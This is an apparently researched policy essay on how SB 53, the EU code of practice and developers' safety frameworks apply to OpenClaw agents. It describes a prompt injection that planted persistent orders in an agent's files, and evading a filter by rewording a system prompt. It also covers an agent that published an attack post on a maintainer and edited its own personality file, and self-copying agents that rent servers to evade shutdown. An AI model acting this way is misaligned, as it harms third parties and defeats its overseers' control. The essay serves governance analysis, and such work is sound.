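The HiddenLayer case, which MITRE recorded on 3 February, is technically the most serious of these. The attack left instructions in the agent's files that would shape its later sessions, so an attacker could have kept giving it orders. In everyday language, the owner of such an agent has lost control of it. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but it requires an injury, so this case wouldn't qualify under any definition.

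An injury to one person would meet this part of the definition if it resulted from the loss of control of a frontier model. An agent could cause such an injury by cancelling a medical appointment or interfering with a heating system, for example. This part is much easier to meet than the one about catastrophic risk and is the most likely to cover a future OpenClaw case.

The billion-dollar figure is hard to reach because it applies to a single incident. Thousands of unrelated thefts from OpenClaw users wouldn't count, even if they totaled more than a billion dollars, but a single attack on many machines might. If one attacker had broken into all 40,214 exposed instances that SecurityScorecard found in early February, the average loss would have had to be almost $25,000 to reach the figure. That isn't impossible for machines connected to bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, but most of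 them probably had much less to steal.

SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm, so a model isn't exempt just because someone else built the harness. In many prompt-injection attacks the model contributes, since it reads the hostile text and selects the harmful action. An intruder with a stolen gateway token can run commands with little involvement from the model, so the exclusion would be more likely to apply.

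The duty to report falls on the model developer, not on OpenClaw's maintainers or users, unless they train frontier models themselves. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies seldom publish how many they used, so some models used with OpenClaw may not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so a developer could have reported an OpenClaw case as a precaution without the public knowing.

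### The EU's code of practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models should assess systemic risks, monitor them after release, and report serious incidents.

METR (2025) wrote an example framework based largely on the code. It treats a risk as systemic if it could foreseeably do widespread damage to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society as a whole. The four main categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk can also spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes companies and projects that build on someone else's model.

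OpenClaw fits this description better than it fits SB 53. Agents running on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on thousands. A developer that followed the code would have good reason to examine that possibility. OpenAI's second framework, which is also its public summary for the EU, allows risk assessments to draw on outside research and on monitoring after release. By spring 2026, there was plenty of outside research on OpenClaw.

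The Act's definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's. It includes serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

Summer Yue's lost email would probably still not qualify, because deleted messages are rarely serious harm to property. The student's dating profile comes closer, since publishing personal information without permission can break EU privacy law. But he had set the agent up himself and told it to explore, so a regulator would first have to decide whether anyone had broken the law and, if so, whether it was the student or the dating site. The case would be stronger if an exposed OpenClaw agent at a European clinic leaked patients' records after a prompt injection. The model's developer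 might then have to report its model's part in the leak, even though it had never dealt with the clinic and had no say in how the clinic set up the agent.

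## Whether safety frameworks should cover agents built by others

A developer could extend its safety framework to OpenClaw agents without promising to prevent every minor harm, such as a deleted email. It could test new models in the most popular third-party harnesses, look for signs of severe harm in the traffic it already receives, and decide in advance when it would cut off an agent's access to its models. How much this would achieve depends on how much control the developer has over an agent it didn't build.

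### What the model's developer controls

The model's developer supplies an agent's ability to plan, write and choose tools, and the model's training strongly affects how often hidden instructions succeed. That is a good reason to test models in OpenClaw, but a weaker reason to hold developers responsible for everything the agents do. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argued that OpenClaw challenges the assumption that one provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. A company that controls all of these can cover the whole agent in its safety framework, but with OpenClaw the deployer decides whether the agent may delete mail or publish a blog post.

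The developer of a hosted model can read each call and often recognise the harness, as Anthropic did when it filtered requests by OpenClaw's system prompt. But a malicious user could reword the prompt to get past such a filter. A harmful call can also look innocent, and to detect it the developer would have to read more of its customers' private correspondence, which many of them would resent.

If a developer finds a problem, it can train the next model differently or stop serving the agent. Neither works as well for open-weight models, because the developer can't cut off people who run the model on their own hardware, and a safer new version protects only those who download it. The developer can still test the model before publishing the weights. Under a framework for open-weight models, developers therefore have to apply nearly all safeguards before release, when nobody knows which harnesses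 people will use.

Sometimes only the model's developer can act on thousands of agents at once. OpenClaw's maintainers can change a default setting, but the change reaches users only when they update, whereas a developer's block takes effect on an agent's next call to the model. Hosting companies can also shut down many agents quickly, though not the ones on people's own computers. Each developer can reach only the agents that use its models. In early December, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, listed 504 models that people had used with OpenClaw.

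### Which models OpenClaw users ran

OpenClaw users can easily switch models. Travis Media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT (And Why Everyone Is)* estimates that switching takes about five minutes, and the agent keeps its memory, scheduled jobs and chat channels. A week before the April cut-off, Hugging Face was telling users who had lost access to Claude that they could ask a coding agent to make the switch.

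OpenRouter publishes the best available figures on which models people switched to. Its rankings count the tokens OpenClaw users sent through OpenRouter over the previous 30 days. The February figures below come from James's *OpenClaw Platform Drives AI Model Usage to Record Highs* (2026), and the May figures come from a copy of OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Leading models, in billions of tokens | Claude models |
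|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Kimi K2.5 (17.3), Gemini 3 Flash (13.6), Trinity Large (8.4) | No figure |
| Early May | GLM 5 Turbo (885), MiniMax M2.7 (859), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (827) | Four in the top 20, totalling 1,807 |
| 4 December | Step 5 Preview (3,030), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1,540), MiniMax M3.1 Flash (1,410) | None in the top ten |

A month after the cut-off, OpenClaw was still using Claude heavily through OpenRouter. The four Claude models in the top 20 accounted for 23 per cent of that group's tokens, more than any other company's models. Some of that traffic may have come from former subscribers who had started paying by the token. By December, Chinese companies' models accounted for about 94 per cent of the tokens used by the top ten models.

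Chinese models were already popular before April and were much cheaper, so Anthropic's restrictions do not explain all of this. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* reported that MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 ranked first and second across all of OpenRouter in February, and Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh in a weekly ranking from late that month. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, a 14 April snapshot of many agent programs, shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 processing less than half as many tokens as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro while costing its users almost twice as much in total.

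OpenRouter's rankings also leave out most of the relevant users. Subscription logins don't go through OpenRouter, so the rankings never included the Claude subscribers whom Anthropic cut off, and they don't include anyone who now runs OpenClaw on a ChatGPT plan or through Claude Code. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that the service carries only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens and notes that it leans towards open models. The figures are good evidence that OpenClaw works with many companies' models, but they can't show how many people left Claude in April.

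Switching models had limits, especially early on. *OpenClaw Model Research* (rlerdorf, 2026), published on 22 February, tested a range of models in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all four tasks. Two small models running locally chose the wrong tools, and GPT-5.3-codex made no tool calls through a subscription login, although it worked through OpenRouter. At that time, an agent that lost access to one leading model would probably have needed another company's hosted model to work well. A handful of developers acting together could therefore have stopped most capable agents. By December, they would also have needed several Chinese companies to cooperate.

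A cut-off can also leave users less safe if they switch to a model that is easier to attack. MiniMax M2.7 was the second most used model in OpenClaw in May, and in Yao and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions succeeded against it about three-quarters of the time. A developer would often protect ordinary users better by continuing to serve them and improving its model.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

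In February, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had never used the agent. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement, and he closed the proposal because an AI had written it. Willison (2026) noted that the project had labelled the task as suitable for newcomers. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to the post, which was about 1,100 words long and accused Shambaugh of prejudice. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post also accused him of "gatekeeping."

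The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days later. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reproduced the operator's account and the agent's personality file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to let people intimidate it, to champion free speech, and not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak.

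It isn't certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh put the probability at 75 per cent, with 20 per cent for an operator who ordered or approved the attack and 5 per cent for a person posing as an AI. He found that the account had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator. In a comment on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Shambaugh thinks that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than how easy such attacks now are to carry out and how hard they are to trace. But it matters for a safety framework, because an attack that a person ordered is misuse, whereas one that an agent chose is evidence about how the model behaves.

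The operator knew the most and could have prevented the attack most easily. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. After the agent reported the angry reaction to the blog post, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional" and left it running. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. Requiring approval before the agent published anything about a named person would have protected him.

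The developer of the model that wrote the post could have known something about the agent, but less than it would have known about its own product. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent did. But the developer would normally have received the agent's personality file in the same call that produced the post, along with whatever the agent had gathered about Shambaugh. Shambaugh pointed out that the companies' own chatbots would refuse to write such an attack. If so, developers already know how to discourage this behaviour and could train models to behave the same way in outside harnesses. Closing the operator's account would have achieved less, because the agent could have switched to another company's model.

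Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog said that bystanders had filled the agent's GitHub pages with Anthropic's test phrase for making Claude refuse to continue. This could have interrupted the agent without anyone's permission while it was running on Claude, but it would not have affected other companies' models.

OpenClaw's maintainers couldn't see the agent because it ran on the operator's machine, but they did control the default personality file it started with. That file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator couldn't say when two of the more combative lines had appeared. Requiring the operator's approval for such changes might not have helped in this case, because the operator kept telling the agent not to ask, but it would at least have left a record of who wrote each line.

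GitHub could see the account's activity, which went on day and night. Longterm Wiki counted 28 repositories under the account, 26 of them copies of other people's projects. This pattern was unusual enough to justify asking the account's owner about it, though many harmless automated accounts also run around the clock. GitHub could have labelled the account as an agent or required a contactable owner. Shambaugh wanted rules for identifying agents and tracing them to their operators, which platforms would have to enforce. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record.

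A framework for catastrophic risk can't reasonably be read to cover one insulting blog post. Ordinary model training, an approval setting and a traceable owner would each have helped Shambaugh more than such a framework. But his case weakens the argument that users accept the risk when they install OpenClaw, because he hadn't installed it.

### Catastrophes and ordinary harm

Safety frameworks are narrow on purpose. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, explains that the frameworks address catastrophic risks while other company policies address present harms. A framework is useful mainly because it can force a company to delay a valuable product. If the same document also covered lost emails and rude blog posts, safety staff would have less time for the worst dangers, and the company would have more reason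 to keep its commitments vague. The federation already considered the first versions too vague.

But a developer can include outside agents in its framework without extending it to lesser harms. It could keep the existing thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks and test whether a model running in OpenClaw reaches them. Developers already do much of this testing, because they use strong harnesses in their evaluations. They would also need to check whether safeguards still work when someone outside the company writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and leaves the agent running for weeks. That seems worth doing, and it wouldn't require developers to investigate smaller incidents like the one involving Summer Yue's inbox.

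Companies also reasonably object to acting alone. A developer that cuts off risky agents loses business, and the agents carry on with a competitor's model. This is a strong argument against relying on cut-offs by individual companies, but a much weaker one against testing or better training, which protect a developer's customers whatever its competitors do. The federation compared the wider problem to climate change, in which harm builds up from many companies' emissions. It concluded that voluntary frameworks handle such risks poorly and can't replace public policy.

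Others place the responsibility mainly with deployers. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) argued that the real risk with OpenClaw is people running capable systems without adequate safeguards, through carelessness or malice. It advised organisations to update their rules on acceptable software, monitor their networks for hidden installations and offer staff approved alternatives. This is sensible advice for employers, but it doesn't help home users, who have no security department, or protect third parties from deployers who don't care.

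In principle, existing law is better suited than safety frameworks to most ordinary harm. Product liability can compensate people injured by defective products, and consumer law can punish a company that misleads customers about what its agent will do. Courts can look at what happened in a particular case, whereas a framework sets general rules before a model's release. But OpenClaw is free software with hundreds of contributors, so it may be hard to identify a seller. Shambaugh couldn't easily have sued an operator whose name he didn't know. In such cases the model developer may be the only company with both money and a billing record, which makes it an attractive target for a lawsuit even if it did little wrong.

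Billing records could also help trace agents. A developer that serves an agent through an API key usually knows who pays for it, and could disclose this under a court order without giving every victim access to private data. Such a disclosure rule would fit better in a usage policy or a law than in a safety framework. It would also fail when the agent runs on a local model, the same gap Shambaugh noticed in the big developers' safety filters.

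### Agents that copy themselves

The harm from OpenClaw agents that copy themselves could grow from a nuisance into something closer to a catastrophe. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), the writer eggsyntax argues that these agents could spread in ways that are hard to control. To copy itself completely, an AI model would have to steal its own weights, which take up about a terabyte for a large model. An OpenClaw agent would only need to copy the roughly 50 kilobytes of text that make up its identity, because the rest of the program is free to download and the copy can use a hosted model over the internet.

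In the essay's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself. The agent uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its personality files and starts the new agent. The danger begins when nobody supervises the copies. They would need money for servers and model use, which they might earn, beg for or steal. Those that spread most successfully would become the most common, and small changes to their files could make later copies better at surviving.

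This has happened on a small scale with ideas, if not with whole agents. Baker Botts described a mock religion on Moltbook in which an agent became a "prophet" by running a script that changed the agent's configuration. The script was harmless, but agents were passing on instructions that altered other agents.

A self-copying agent is closer to what safety frameworks were originally meant to address than a leaked password is. The Federation of American Scientists recorded that Anthropic's first policy covered a model capable of gathering resources and "surviving in the real world while avoiding being shut down." By early 2026, Anthropic's thresholds covered weapons and AI research instead. A spreading agent could still fall under OpenAI's cyberattack category if it broke into computers to run on them. Its damage might also count as a single incident under California's law, while losses from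 unrelated thefts would not.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. Eggsyntax compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which are expensive but don't threaten civilisation, and in the comments put the chance of serious harm in 2026 at under 20 per cent. Capable agents then depended on a few companies' models, so those companies could have intervened effectively. A commenter who ran an OpenClaw agent said that the best models were expensive and that the agent was passive, often asking permission even for things its owner wanted it to do. The commenter expected the risk to become more serious once open models could match Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps within six to nine months, a period that ends this December. OpenRouter's latest rankings suggest that cheaper models are now good enough for a lot of everyday agent work, but they aren't evidence that those models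 would copy themselves unprompted.

Blocking by one developer could even make the problem worse. Another commenter compared it to stopping a course of antibiotics early. If a company blocked most self-copying agents but left some running, the survivors would tend to be those that could switch models or disguise their calls. This effect depends on there already being many varied agents, and eggsyntax replied that it might matter less with only a handful. Early action by several developers and hosting companies together would therefore be much more useful than a late block by one.

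Developers can prepare before any such agent appears. The essay proposes testing whether a model in a harness like OpenClaw can open a hosting account, pay for it, keep itself running for a week and make more copies of itself. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute dated April 2025, already covers some of this and measures obtaining money and computing power separately from stealing weights. Such tests would fit easily into an existing framework because they measure what a model can do. A model's tendency to copy itself is harder to measure because it may depend on the personality file. Eggsyntax suggests repeating the tests with many personalities, which a developer could do before release without knowing who will run the agent.
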